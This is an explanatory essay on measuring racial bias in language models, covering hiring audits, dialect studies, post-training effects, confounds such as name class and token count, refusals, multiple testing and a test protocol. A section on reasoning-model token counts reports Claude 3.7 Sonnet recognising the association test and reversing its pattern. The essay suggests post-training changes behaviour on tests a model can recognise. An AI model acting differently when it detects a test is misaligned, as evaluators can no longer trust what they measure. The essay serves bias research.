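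These results don't extend to all medical decisions. Young and Matthews cite an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients. They also cite another study that found differences in pain treatment by race and gender in the much older GPT-2 and GPT-3.

### Reversed discrimination and reversed outcomes

A model that slightly favours Black applicants reverses the discrimination found in the hiring experiments. It doesn't necessarily reverse the racial hierarchy in jobs, because those experiments compare identical résumés, whereas real applicants' résumés differ. Unequal schooling, family wealth and past discrimination can affect a résumé before an employer sees it.

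Suppose 40 percent of White applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants have strong résumés. An employer interviews half of the applicants with strong résumés and a tenth of the others, whatever their race. The interview rates are then 26 percent for White applicants and 22 percent for Black applicants, a gap of 4 percentage points without any discrimination at the interview stage. The next table adds racial preferences to this invented example, keeping the White rate fixed and raising or lowering the Black rate by the size of each preference.

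| Treatment of identical résumés | White interview rate | Black interview rate | White lead | Ratio to the lead under human screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human employers: White favoured by 2.1 points | 26% | 19.9% | 6.1 | 1 |
| Equal treatment | 26% | 22% | 4 | 0.66 |
| Black favoured by 0.6 points | 26% | 22.6% | 3.4 | 0.56 |
| Black favoured by 3 points | 26% | 25% | 1 | 0.16 |
| Black favoured by 6 points | 26% | 28% | −2 | −0.33 |

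The preferences of 0.6 and 3 points are about the median and the maximum among the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested. Both reverse the discrimination, but in this example they only narrow the gap in interviews. A preference of 6 points, at the low end of what Karvonen and Marks found in commercial models with Meta's details, reverses both the discrimination and the gap. The preference needed to reverse the gap depends on the applicants. If both groups had equally strong résumés, any preference for Black applicants would put them ahead.

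Even then, employers still choose whom to hire from the people they interview, and new employees join a workforce that earlier decisions shaped. A change in interview rates would take years to alter who holds management jobs, and probably longer to affect the gap in household wealth.

Favouring a minority can also widen an existing gap. In the advert experiment, the models gave Asian candidates higher average scores than White candidates for jobs including software engineering and data analysis. Asian Americans are already much more likely than White Americans to work in professional occupations. If employers favour White applicants over Asian applicants with identical résumés, a model that scores Asian candidates higher would reverse that discrimination but amplify the existing gap in professional employment.

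## Why does the direction change between tests of the same model?

Most newer models in the hiring audits either favoured Black applicants or treated Black and White applicants about equally. But similar models rate Black people worse on other questions, and sometimes on the same question when a different cue signals race. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) found both patterns in the same 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick.

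### Less disciplined but more hireable

The models read short self-introductions with a first name and a few bland remarks, such as "I enjoy quiet moments at home." Törnberg paired texts that differed only in the name, which was typical of White Americans in one text and of Black, Asian, Arab or Hispanic people in the other. The models then answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the person, giving about 4 million answers in total. The gap is the percentage of yes answers for the minority name minus the percentage for the White name.

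With Black names, 18 of the 19 models were more likely to call the person aggressive, by an average of 1.2 percentage points, and 18 were less likely to call the person self-disciplined, by 6 points. With Asian names, 17 models were more likely to call the person intelligent (4.3 points), but 18 were less likely to call the person confident (3.6 points). The results for Asian names resemble the stereotype of Asian Americans as clever but unsuited to leadership.

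The direction reversed for hireability, where all 19 models rated people with Arab names as hireable more often than people with White names, by an average of 7.6 points. All 19 also favoured Black names, by 3.1 points, and 17 favoured Asian names, by 3 points. Hispanic names had no advantage.

Most of these gaps are too small to be reliable for any single model. Only 116 of the 2,964 comparisons were significant after correction, including one of the 19 for aggression with Black names and none for hireability with Black names. The agreement between models is stronger evidence. If each model were equally likely to lean either way, at least 18 of 19 would lean the same way only about once in 13,000 tries. However, all the models were tested on the same names, so an oddity in the list could have shifted all their results in one direction. The Black list includes old-fashioned names such as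 Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which may suggest age as well as race.

Some results also contradict stereotypes. Eighteen models were less likely to call people with Arab names angry, and 17 were more likely to call people with Hispanic names intelligent.

### The same question in a different dialect

In a second experiment, Törnberg used dialect as the cue. African American English has its own consistent grammar. For instance, it uses "be" for habits and can leave out "is" where Standard American English requires it. Törnberg wrote 15 introductions and 20 messages in both dialects, with the same content, and never told the models anyone's race.

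The table compares the two experiments. Each cell gives the average gap in percentage points and the number of models that leaned that way.

| The person or text is... | Black name compared with White name | African American English compared with Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3.1 (19 of 19) | −30.5 (19 of 19) |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 (18) | −14.8 (16) |
| An educated speaker | −2.0 (15) | −68.8 (19) |
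| Professional in tone | −0.9 (15) | −77.4 (19) |
| Poor | +0.5 (12) | +7.8 (16) |

On hireability, every model favoured Black names and penalised African American English. The dialect penalty was statistically significant in 14 models and about ten times the size of the name advantage. Llama 4 Maverick never associated speakers of Standard American English with prison, but it made that association in 22 percent of its answers about African American English.

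The gap in professional tone is harder to interpret because the question is partly about the writing itself, and a model might mark down informal text in any dialect. Informal texts in Standard American English would have helped separate a penalty for informality from a penalty for the dialect.

### Stated race and hidden cues

One possible explanation is that models respond more favourably when race is easy to recognise. The main evidence comes from an older study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), which adapted the matched-guise method. Linguists have used this method since 1960. They play people recordings in two languages or dialects and ask them to judge the speakers' character. Hofmann and colleagues instead gave models texts in African American English or Standard American English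 and measured which adjectives the models associated with each writer. One text began "I be so happy" and its counterpart began "I am so happy".

The researchers also asked the models directly about African Americans. GPT-4's strongest associations with African Americans were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Its strongest associations with writers of African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The models also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs and more often chose the death penalty for defendants whose statements were in the dialect.

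Hofmann and colleagues compared the adjectives that the models associated with the dialect with those that Americans had chosen to describe African Americans in studies from 1933 to 2012. The models' adjectives most resembled the 1933 answers and were even more negative. But the people in those studies were judging a named racial group and the models were judging a dialect, so the comparison doesn't establish that the models amplified human prejudice. People's ratings of the same texts would be a closer reference. Experiments with human listeners find prejudice in the same direction. In one, listeners judged a Black speaker giving an alibi to be more criminal and less trustworthy when the speaker used African American English.

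Newer models still respond to dialect, as Törnberg's results show. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on 17,479 real posts and their translations into Standard American English. The models gave the two versions different sentiment labels (positive, negative or neutral) in 15 to 53 percent of pairs. Some of this was general instability, since two models often changed their label between two African American English versions of the same post. When the researchers kept only posts whose two African American English versions received the same label, the standard version still received a different one in 13 to 48 percent of cases. These figures don't show which dialect received the more favourable label.

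The same study gave models the beginning of a post in African American English and asked them to choose between two endings. Four of the six models chose the Standard American English ending more often. Gemma 3 chose the African American English ending 63 percent of the time, but only 43 percent of the time on a separate set of posts, so a model's preference can change direction with the sample.

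The direction must depend on the question as well as on how visible race is. In Törnberg's first experiment, every question used the same names, but Black names lowered ratings of self-discipline and raised ratings of hireability.

### Overcorrection in post-training

Törnberg suggests that post-training has overcorrected one well-known form of discrimination. Swapping names on job applications is a familiar fairness test, so developers may have trained models not to penalise applicants with minority names. This training could have made models favour those applicants while leaving other racial associations in place.

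This is a hypothesis, because Törnberg didn't test any base models, which have completed only the first stage of training. It also only partly fits the differences between groups. The best-known hiring experiments compare Black and White names, but Arab names gained more than twice as much as Black names, and Hispanic names gained nothing.

More direct evidence comes from Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, who compared ten base models with their post-trained versions. The models judged invented candidates for 177 occupations, and each profile stated the candidate's race. The researchers measured the racial gap as:

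log discrimination ratio = log(hiring rate for Black candidates ÷ hiring rate for White candidates)

Post-training raised the ratio, which is positive when a model favours Black candidates, by 0.077, an increase of 413 percent. This implies that the base models selected Black candidates about 2 percent more often than White candidates, and the post-trained versions about 10 percent more often. In experiments with human employers, Black candidates received 32 percent fewer positive responses. The post-trained models therefore reversed the human pattern, but the base models already leaned slightly towards Black candidates on average, and post-training strengthened that lean.

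The 413 percent figure also overstates how much post-training increased the effect of race in particular. The base models gave almost no weight to candidates' qualifications, and post-training increased that weight by 235 to 352 percent. Much of the growth in the racial gap could therefore come from the models becoming more sensitive to everything in the profile. By a rough calculation, the weight of race relative to qualifications rose by only 13 to 53 percent.

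The amount of information in a profile also mattered. When a profile left out work experience, post-training lowered Black candidates' hiring rate relative to White candidates' by about 5 percent. So two tests of the same model could produce different racial gaps because one used fuller résumés.

Wang and colleagues also examined the post-training data for Olmo 3, an open model. Statements supporting equality in its safety examples were 40 percent less common for disabled people than for racial groups. Across the models they tested, post-training increased the advantage for Black candidates and worsened the penalty for disabled ones. This fits the idea that post-training helps the groups defended in its examples, but the data come from one model family. In their résumé audit, Gao and colleagues found that models with a larger preference for Black applicants also tended to have a larger preference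 for women, perhaps because post-training affects both preferences.

### Hiring surveys and less direct tests

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) compared how about 500 Americans and 11 models, five of them base models, answered the same hiring survey. Race had no significant effect on the people's answers. Llama and Mistral models favoured African American candidates, while Qwen models slightly favoured White ones. The Llama and Mistral models therefore reversed the racial gap found among employers in field experiments, who favoured White candidates, but introduced a gap relative to the survey respondents.

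The researchers then gave the models two less direct tests. In one, they asked about two people from different groups without giving enough information to answer, so the correct answer was "unknown". The score is positive when a model's wrong answers tend to follow stereotypes. For race, all 11 scores were positive but small, between 0.4 and 5.7.

Weeber and colleagues conclude that post-training reduced bias on this test, but the race scores fell in only three of the five pairs of base and post-trained models. They rose from 0.8 to 5.7 in Mistral 7B and from 1.3 to 3.4 in Llama 8B. The base models often gave unusable answers, so their low scores may reflect failure to do the task more than fairness.

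In the other test, models continued the openings of Wikipedia articles. Their text about African Americans was more toxic than their text about European Americans, but also more positive in sentiment. So with the same models and prompts, the direction depended on whether the researchers measured toxicity or sentiment.

Weeber and colleagues suspect that stating a person's group in a survey question triggers socially approved answers that models learned in post-training. They call this a hypothesis because they didn't examine the models' internal workings or train any models.

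### Association tests

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to study associations that people may not report. In the race version, people sort faces and words by pressing one of two keys. They are usually faster when Black faces share a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones.

Language models don't press keys, so Bai, Wang and colleagues created a written version in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024). The model receives a list of words and writes one of two group labels beside each. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the scoring method, which for a race test would be:

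score = (share of pleasant words paired with White) + (share of unpleasant words paired with Black) − 1

A model that paired 70 percent of the pleasant words with White and 80 percent of the unpleasant words with Black would score 0.5. A score of 0 means no association, and a negative score means the reverse of the stereotype. Bai and colleagues found stereotypical associations in models that had shown little bias when asked directly. The score can also change with a model's settings. Turning on step-by-step reasoning lowered the score in some types of model, according to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*.

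*Aligned but Blind* (2025) used a similar test to compare a base model with its post-trained version. Post-training reduced bias on direct questions about race, but it raised the rate at which the model associated "black" with negative words from 64.1 to 91.4 percent, where 50 percent would mean no association. When the prompts included racial names, the post-trained model's rate fell to 38.5 percent, which reversed the direction of the association.

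The paper's explanation is that post-trained models treat "black" and "white" as colours when the context is unclear, so they don't apply what they learned about racial fairness. If so, the 91.4 percent figure may partly measure associations with colour. English links black with mourning and evil for reasons that needn't involve race, so the increase doesn't prove that post-training strengthened a racial association.

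Dialect tests avoid this ambiguity. *Aligning to What?* (2025) measured dialect associations in Llama 3 and Mistral before and after training on people's preferences between answers. Most of Mistral's associations didn't change significantly, and Llama 3's changed only slightly more. This is the clearest evidence that post-training can leave hidden associations in place. However, the study used public training data, and a company's fuller post-training might have a larger effect.

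*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examined the neurons, or individual computing units, that contribute to social bias in Olmo 3. Their distribution across the network's layers barely changed over eight stages of post-training. This is compatible with the change in hiring decisions that Wang and colleagues found, because neurons can stay in the same layers while their effect on an answer changes.

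### Claude's reversed pattern

*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) used a measure closer to human reaction time. It counted the tokens, or pieces of text, in the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before answering. Lee and Lai told a model to sort names according to a stereotype, such as White names with "pleasant" and Black names with "unpleasant", and then according to the opposite pairing. If the model uses more tokens for the opposite pairing, that resembles the delay in human reaction times.

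Three of the ten tests were about race and three were about gender, including one that paired men with careers and women with families. The table shows the difference in average token counts divided by the spread of the counts. A positive number means the model used more tokens for the pairing that goes against the usual association.

| Model | Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | Three race tests | Three gender tests |
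|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.04 | 0.64 to 0.72 | 0.53 to 1.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.72 | 0.09 to 0.21 | 0.28 to 0.49 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.02 | 0.06 to 0.19 | 0.37 to 0.45 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 1.45 | 0.15 to 0.43 | 0.20 to 0.47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.24 | −0.45 to −0.32 | −0.74 to −0.56 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, followed the usual pattern for flowers and insects but reversed it in all three race tests and all three gender tests. In its reasoning, it often discussed bias and sometimes named the Implicit Association Test. Lee and Lai think safety training probably caused the reversal. That would fit the idea that post-training changes behaviour on tests a model can recognise. But Claude named the test more often in the condition where it used fewer tokens, so recognising the test doesn't simply explain the longer reasoning.

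Refusals make Claude's race results hard to interpret. The published counts imply that it refused about 79 percent of the race prompts that asked for the stereotypical pairing, but about 14 percent of those that asked for the opposite. The main analysis leaves out refusals, so it compares a small share of the stereotypical prompts with most of the others. Claude may have come close to refusing many of the stereotypical prompts it did answer, which could have made its reasoning on them longer.

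Lee and Lai report that including the refusals made no substantial difference for Claude. However, the effect sizes and margins of error are almost identical with and without them, which is surprising because including them would nearly double the number of answers.

The instructions in this test determined which names went with which words, and the test measured only how much text Claude produced before answering. Even a clear reversal therefore wouldn't mean that Claude favoured Black people.

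### Separate internal features

Another possible explanation is that a model processes different racial cues in different parts of its network. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) investigated this in three small open models, using sentences from hospital notes. Some sentences stated the patient's race, while others gave only an indirect cue, such as needing a Spanish interpreter.

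The researchers identified neurons associated with each kind of cue and checked which words those neurons made more likely. For stated race, these were words such as "African" and "Asian". For indirect cues, they were places, such as Haiti and the Caribbean for Black patients and Russia for White patients, many of whom spoke Russian in these records. The two sets of neurons overlapped only partly, so a stated race and an indirect cue could affect an answer differently.

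To test whether the neurons influenced answers, Hu and colleagues asked the models to guess patients' race from indirect cues, then reversed the effect of selected neurons on the misclassified cases. Llama 3.1 8B had misclassified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Reversing the stated-race neurons corrected about 80 percent of Llama's errors and all of Qwen's. Reversing the indirect-cue neurons worked less well.

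The intervention could have corrected the models' answers without improving their understanding of the clues. The models had three options, and the intervention suppressed the neurons that promoted the wrong one, such as "Asian" when the answer was "White". The task also asked for a racial label, so neurons that promote racial words had an obvious role. The study shows that separate features could produce opposite directions, but it doesn't show that they do, because it didn't test hiring, character ratings or dialect.

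Some cues seem to affect models through the same internal representation, since Karvonen and Marks's edit to a single "race direction" worked for both names and colleges. Dialect may work differently. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* calculated a separate "dialect direction", and adding it made models choose endings in the matching dialect 18 to 24 percentage points more often. A useful test would be to remove the race direction while models judge Törnberg's dialect texts. If the hireability penalty disappeared, the models' representation of race would be contributing to it, but if the penalty remained, the models would probably be reacting to the dialect itself.

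## What can make a measured direction false?

A name-swap test measures the effect of race only if race is the only thing the swap changes. First names also hint at class, age and birthplace, and a model may respond to any of these.

### What names signal besides race

Class is especially hard to separate from race. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, used New York birth records to choose first names, then asked 7,881 Americans which race they associated with them. About 92 percent of children named DaQuan or Jabari had Black mothers, but only 12.8 percent of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 56.8 percent of the Jabaris' mothers. Respondents recognised Black names as Black 91.8 percent of the time when the names came from the quarter with the least educated mothers, but only 59.5 percent when they came from the quarter with the most educated mothers.

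A researcher who picks the most recognisable Black names will tend to pick names that also suggest a poorer family. Suppose a model gives Jake and Jabari 80 points each, and Jordy and DaQuan 70 each. Jordy is a White name more common among less educated mothers. Race makes no difference to these invented scores, but a researcher who compared only Jake with DaQuan would find an apparent 10-point racial gap. Including all four kinds of name reveals the mistake. Adding a typically Black surname also helps, because it raised recognition of Black first names from 75.0 to 82.5 percent.

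People infer class from names. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 11,530 people and found that Americans assumed people with Black and Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with White and Asian names. Mentioning an Ivy League degree made the perceived class gap between Black and White names much smaller, so stating education in a test profile is a partial remedy. Employers may behave differently, since Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that they inferred class from names. But models seem to infer it. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a test of decisions in hiring, lending and medicine, found that models identified the intended race almost perfectly and that their estimates of social status varied with it.

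The age a name suggests can affect a model's choices more than the race it suggests. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six models to fill blanks in sentences by choosing between two first names. Across 300,000 answers, gender had the largest effect, followed by age, the name's popularity and then race. The models tended to prefer older, more popular and White names. A preference for older names could therefore have offset some of the bias against the old-fashioned Black names in Törnberg's test. Researchers could use birth records by decade to match the name lists on age.

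With Asian and Hispanic names, the effect of race is especially easy to confuse with the effect of perceived birthplace. A model may treat Hiroshi Tanaka as an immigrant and Kevin Tanaka as American-born. Testing both names, or stating where the person grew up, would help separate the two effects.

Even one unusual name can create an apparent direction. When Young and Matthews signalled race through names, Gemma 3 rated the pain of all seven other groups slightly higher than that of White men. They used two White male names, and the other patients scored on average 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh. If they had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported a small reversal of the bias found among doctors. Researchers can guard against this by using many names per group and repeating the analysis with each name left out in turn. *Auditing a Moving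 Target* (2026), a study of start-up founders, acknowledges that it had only three names for each combination of gender and origin, and that nobody had checked how people perceived them.

### Rare names and token counts

Models read text as tokens, and a common name is often a single token, while a rare one is often split into several. White men's names appear most often in training text, so they are more likely to be single tokens. A model could then treat White and Black names differently partly because it represents common and rare names differently.

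In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) separated the two effects using 686 names grouped by race, gender and number of tokens. They put each name into multiple-choice questions about everyday situations and recorded which words in the wrong answers misled the model. For example, wrong answers containing "violent" misled it in 183 of 5,457 attempts when the person was called Nichelle. This gave each name a list of error rates, one for each word.

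The researchers then checked whether they could tell which group a name belonged to using only the model's error rates for that name. If the model treated two groups alike, the guesses would be right about half the time. For BERT, an early language model, the guesses were right almost every time in most comparisons. This held for Black and White women's names with the same number of tokens, and for Black women's names with different numbers of tokens, so race and token count each affected the model's answers. The effects were weaker in two other early models. The method can show that a model treats names differently, but not which names it favours.

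The remedy is to compare names with similar frequencies and the same number of tokens. Researchers must count tokens separately for each model, because "Nancy" is one token in BERT but two in GPT-2.

### Answer order and labels

The order in which candidates are listed can reverse the measured direction. Suppose a model picks the first of two equal candidates 70 percent of the time, and being Black raises a candidate's chance by 5 points. If the White candidate always comes first, that candidate wins 65 percent of the time, and the model appears to favour White people. With the order swapped, the Black candidate wins 75 percent of the time, so Black candidates win 55 percent of the time across both orders. Averaging over both orders corrects the error, and in longer lists each group should appear equally often in each position.

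Models can also lean towards certain answers whatever the question. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) tested 12 open models on questions for which each answer was correct equally often. All 12 leaned towards "No" on yes-or-no questions, and most leaned strongly towards "1" when the options were 0, 1 and 2.

A general tendency to answer "No" affects both names in a pair, so it wouldn't create a racial gap by itself. But if a model defaults to "No" more often for unfamiliar names, it will seem to disfavor people with those names when asked whether to interview them, and to favor them when asked whether to reject them. Asking both questions would expose the problem.

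Bhatt and Ivanova's own correction uses about 100 practice questions with known answers:

corrected score = log-probability of an answer − average log-probability of that answer in the practice questions

The correction has to be recalculated for each test. When the researchers applied a correction to a different model or prompt format, it kept at least 80 percent of its benefit in only about 10 percent of cases.

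Differences in application quality can also produce a false reversal. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, they saw an apparent racial gap of −0.32, opposite in direction to their earlier result. But the applications with Black names happened to be weaker. With the original wording, they had averaged 2.96 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.39 for the others. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the gap shrank to −0.01.

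### Uneven refusals

A model may refuse some questions about race, and the answers it gives may be unrepresentative. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) asked models to infer race from the names of 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no usable label for 75.0 percent of Black voters, 67.5 percent of White voters, 29.4 percent of Asian voters and 18.2 percent of Hispanic voters. For these voters, it refused, answered "Unknown" or chose a category outside the study. The labels it gave voters in the four groups were right 89.3 percent of the time, but they implied that 9.7 percent of the sample was Black, when the true figure was 25 percent.

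The missing answers also distorted comparisons between groups. White voters in the sample were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but Haiku's labels implied a gap of 10.3 years. Pipal and colleagues divided the error into two parts:

total error (6.0 years) = error from wrong labels (1.6) + error from missing labels (4.4)

Haiku returned "Unknown" more often for older Black voters, so the Black voters it labeled were unusually young. Filling in the missing labels with another tool almost eliminated this age error. But the remaining wrong labels mixed the groups together, so the combined labels understated the 53-point gap in Democratic registration between Black and White voters by 26 points.

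Studies that infer the race of fictional characters from their names face the same risk. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, reports that a standard method based on surnames and neighbourhoods too often labels Black voters in wealthy areas as White. In a study of wealth, that error could make the Black group look poorer than it is.

Refusals can also reverse the result of a decision test. Suppose a model would approve 60 of 100 White applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants if it always answered. It answers for every White applicant, but refuses to answer for 30 of the 50 Black applicants it would have rejected. It approves 50 of the remaining 70 Black applicants, or 71 percent. Black applicants now seem to have an 11-point advantage instead of a 10-point disadvantage.

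A researcher can check for this by counting every refusal first as a rejection and then as an approval. The Black approval rate could be anywhere from 50 to 80 percent, a range that includes the White rate of 60 percent, so the direction is undetermined.

Rewording the prompt to avoid refusals can make the labels less accurate. In a trial with 200 names, describing the task as academic research raised the share that Haiku labelled from 50 to 82 percent, but its accuracy fell from 80 to 61 percent. Researchers should therefore report refusals for each group and test whether the rates differ. In their larger study, Young and Matthews had 70 invalid answers out of 58,080. They found no sign that these depended on the patient's race or sex, but with so few, they could have detected only a large imbalance.

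### Preferences created by forced choices

Minority candidates appeared to be at a disadvantage in Chen and Xiao's test until ties were allowed, and this apparent disadvantage seems to have come from the test itself. When forced to choose, the models usually picked whichever résumé came first. They also tended to choose résumés with an extra section on activities and interests over otherwise identical ones. This preference was strongest when the section contained no ethnic clues, and it appeared for all five ethnic backgrounds, including Anglo. A preference for complete-looking résumés could therefore look like a preference for one group over another.

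A list of suggested answers can also create false findings. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models a list of possible purposes and asked them to choose the purpose of an earlier request. The models labeled 70 percent of disguised racial comparisons as fairness tests, but also 74 percent of comparisons with no racial difference. When they described the purpose in their own words, they called only 2 percent of the disguised comparisons fairness tests.

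The failed-exam test has a similar weakness because the model must choose one of four causes and can't answer that the sentence doesn't explain the failure. Adding that option, or asking for a free-text explanation, would show how often the model makes a racial distinction without being forced to. But ties can hide small preferences, so a test should also mix candidates of different quality, as Vohra and Ravikiran did.

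### Racial clues that remain without a name

A résumé without a name may still reveal the applicant's background, though researchers sometimes treat it as free of race when they compare it to a version with a name. Chen and Xiao wrote 620 résumés with identical work histories and the same statement about language skills, changing only the section on community work, activities and interests. Models identified the intended background 75.7 percent of the time. They were always right when the clues were most explicit, and their success ranged from 8.6 to 69.0 percent when the clues were faintest.

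If a résumé meant to be neutral already suggests that the applicant is Black, adding a Black name may change little, so the test will underestimate the effect of race. Adding a White name to that résumé creates a mixed signal. A model that writes the résumé itself may also add such clues. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger and Veit, 2026) tests for this by having models write German résumés from identical profiles under different names, then removing direct identifiers and checking whether gender and ethnicity can still be recovered.

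Before using a résumé as a neutral control, researchers can ask several models to guess the applicant's race, with "cannot determine" as an option. If the models guess correctly more often than chance, the résumé needs editing, but deleting whole sections may remove useful qualifications. A correct guess doesn't prove discrimination, since Chen and Xiao found almost no difference in the scores their models gave.

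### Chance findings

At the usual 5 percent threshold, a test has a 5 percent chance of reporting a gap when none exists. If a researcher runs 240 tests on a model with no racial gaps, the expected number of false findings is:

240 × 0.05 = 12

About six false findings would favour each side, so the researcher could find examples of both amplification and reversal. If the tests were independent, their number would usually fall between 5 and 19, and the chance of no false findings would be less than 1 in 200,000.

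The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 ÷ 240, or about 0.0002. A less strict method, Benjamini–Hochberg, limits the expected share of false findings among the results it flags. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes the steps. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, where a p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real gap, and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. That result and every result with a smaller p-value count as findings. With 240 tests, the cutoff for the tenth p-value is about 0.002.

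Comparisons that share data can all be wrong in the same direction. Young and Matthews's study compared several groups with the same answers about White men. If those answers happened to be unusually low, every other group would appear to be favoured. Of the study's 1,386 comparisons, 25 had p-values below 0.05. Independent tests would produce about 69 by chance, but the researchers don't use that benchmark, partly because of the shared answers.

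A correction can also make real effects impossible to detect. With only six cases, the smallest p-value the method could produce was 2 ÷ 64, or 0.031, so no result from those cases could remain significant after correction, however large the gap. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence of equality.

Random variation between runs can also create a false direction. When Young and Matthews sent Ministral 3 the same prompt twice with different random settings, its pain rating changed in 35 percent of pairs. Across their larger study, changing the patient's identity typically altered answers only half a percentage point more often than repeating the same prompt.

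When researchers compare racial gaps with such variation, they need to use the same number of runs as groups. For six groups, the fair comparison is the range, from the highest score to the lowest, across six repeated runs that use the same name. Morla and colleagues show that even when there is no racial gap, the range across six groups averages about 2.25 times the difference between two repeated runs, because six draws have more chances to include extreme values. In an earlier draft of their paper, they found a ratio of about 2.4 and mistook it for substantial disparity.

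Researchers can also test a method by adding a known bias to some data and none to the rest. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) did this with variants of published methods for finding disadvantaged subgroups. Two of the variants reported a false finding in every dataset without an added bias, and only about 1 percent of the subgroups they flagged were real. Vohra and Ravikiran's method performed better. It measured an added disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, though the margin of error for the smaller one included zero.

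### A test protocol

The following steps apply these remedies to a model that screens job applicants.

1. State the hierarchy and the outcome. Here, the question could be whether the model reverses employers' preference for White applicants over Black applicants with the same qualifications.
2. Choose the reference and the scale before seeing any results. The reference could be the gap in callbacks among employers, with percentage points as the main scale and log-odds as a check. Also decide how small a difference would count as mirroring.
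3. Validate the cues. Ask people and the model what race, class, age and birthplace each name suggests, match the names on frequency and token count, and check the résumés for other racial clues.
4. Run both visible and hidden cues. State race in one version, use names in another and dialect in a third, and report each separately. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) finds that different cues for the same group lead to different average outcomes, so one can't stand in for another.
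5. Swap the positions of candidates and answers, and allow ties.
6. Record every refusal by group, and recalculate the gap with refusals counted both ways.
7. Collect a human baseline by giving recruiters the same files, names and instructions.
8. Give the uncertainty for both the model and the reference. If the human gap is 4 points with a margin of 1, and the model's gap is 5 with a margin of 2, the difference is 1 point with a margin of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2. The two gaps have the same direction, but this test can't show which is larger.
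9. Repeat the comparison with a second reference, such as equal treatment or another study of employers.

In the table, a result is clear if it remains after correction for multiple tests and does not depend on the order of the answers or how refusals are treated.

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Same direction as the reference, and clearly larger | Amplification relative to that reference |
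| Same direction, and clearly smaller | Dampening relative to that reference |
| Same direction, with the whole margin of error inside the range chosen for mirroring | Mirroring |
| Same direction, but the difference in size is uncertain | Same direction, relative size undetermined |
| Clearly the opposite direction | Reversal for the cue and task tested |
| The model's margin of error includes zero, or counting refusals differently changes the direction | Direction undetermined |
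| Visible and hidden cues give clear but opposite directions | A separate verdict for each cue, with no overall direction |
| Two references give different verdicts | Both verdicts, each with its reference named |

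## Should a model's answers match real statistics?

A careful test can show that a model favours one group more than employers do, but not whether it should. People tend to take one of three positions on that question. *Accuracy* means a model should report the world as it is, including its inequalities. *Equal treatment* means a person's race should not change how a model judges them. *Correction* means a model should not reproduce patterns that injustice helped to create, even if the figures are right, and may need to counteract them.

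### One profession, three tasks

If a user asks what share of American doctors are Asian, the answer is 22.4 percent, and any other figure is a mistake. Adjusting such figures to make groups look more equal has little benefit and can be counterproductive. For example, a model that understated the wealth gap between Black and White households would make the inequality look smaller to the people trying to reduce it.

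If the user asks for a story about a doctor, there is no true answer about the doctor's race. A model that matched the workforce would make the doctor Asian in about 22 of every 100 stories. Matching the population, which sounds more egalitarian, would cut that number to 6. Someone who favours correction might instead want more Black and Hispanic doctors than either figure implies, so that readers stop expecting doctors to belong to other groups. The case for correction is strongest here, because the choice doesn't deprive a real person of a job and the story makes no claim about the workforce. But someone must still decide which patterns are unjust and how far to counteract them. Accuracy also matters again if the user sets the story in a Mississippi hospital in 1950, where segregation determined who could work and who could be a patient.

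If a hospital uses the model to assess a real applicant, none of these shares matters, because the file contains the applicant's licence, training and references. Equal treatment is the natural standard. Defenders of correction can argue that treating files equally preserves the effects of unequal schooling. They can add that a model with a slight preference for Black applicants, like several in the hiring audits, would offset the opposite preference among employers. But the model has no way to identify which applicants other employers have rejected unfairly. An applicant who lost an interview because of the model's preference would be penalised for discrimination that someone else committed, and if many companies bought the same model, the same people would lose out each time.

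### When the right answer differs between groups

Most bias tests assume that a model should treat groups the same in every task. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 tests and classed 32 as rewarding models for ignoring group differences. They argue that ignoring these differences causes its own errors. For example, Claude answered that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women, and Gemini recommended the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China.

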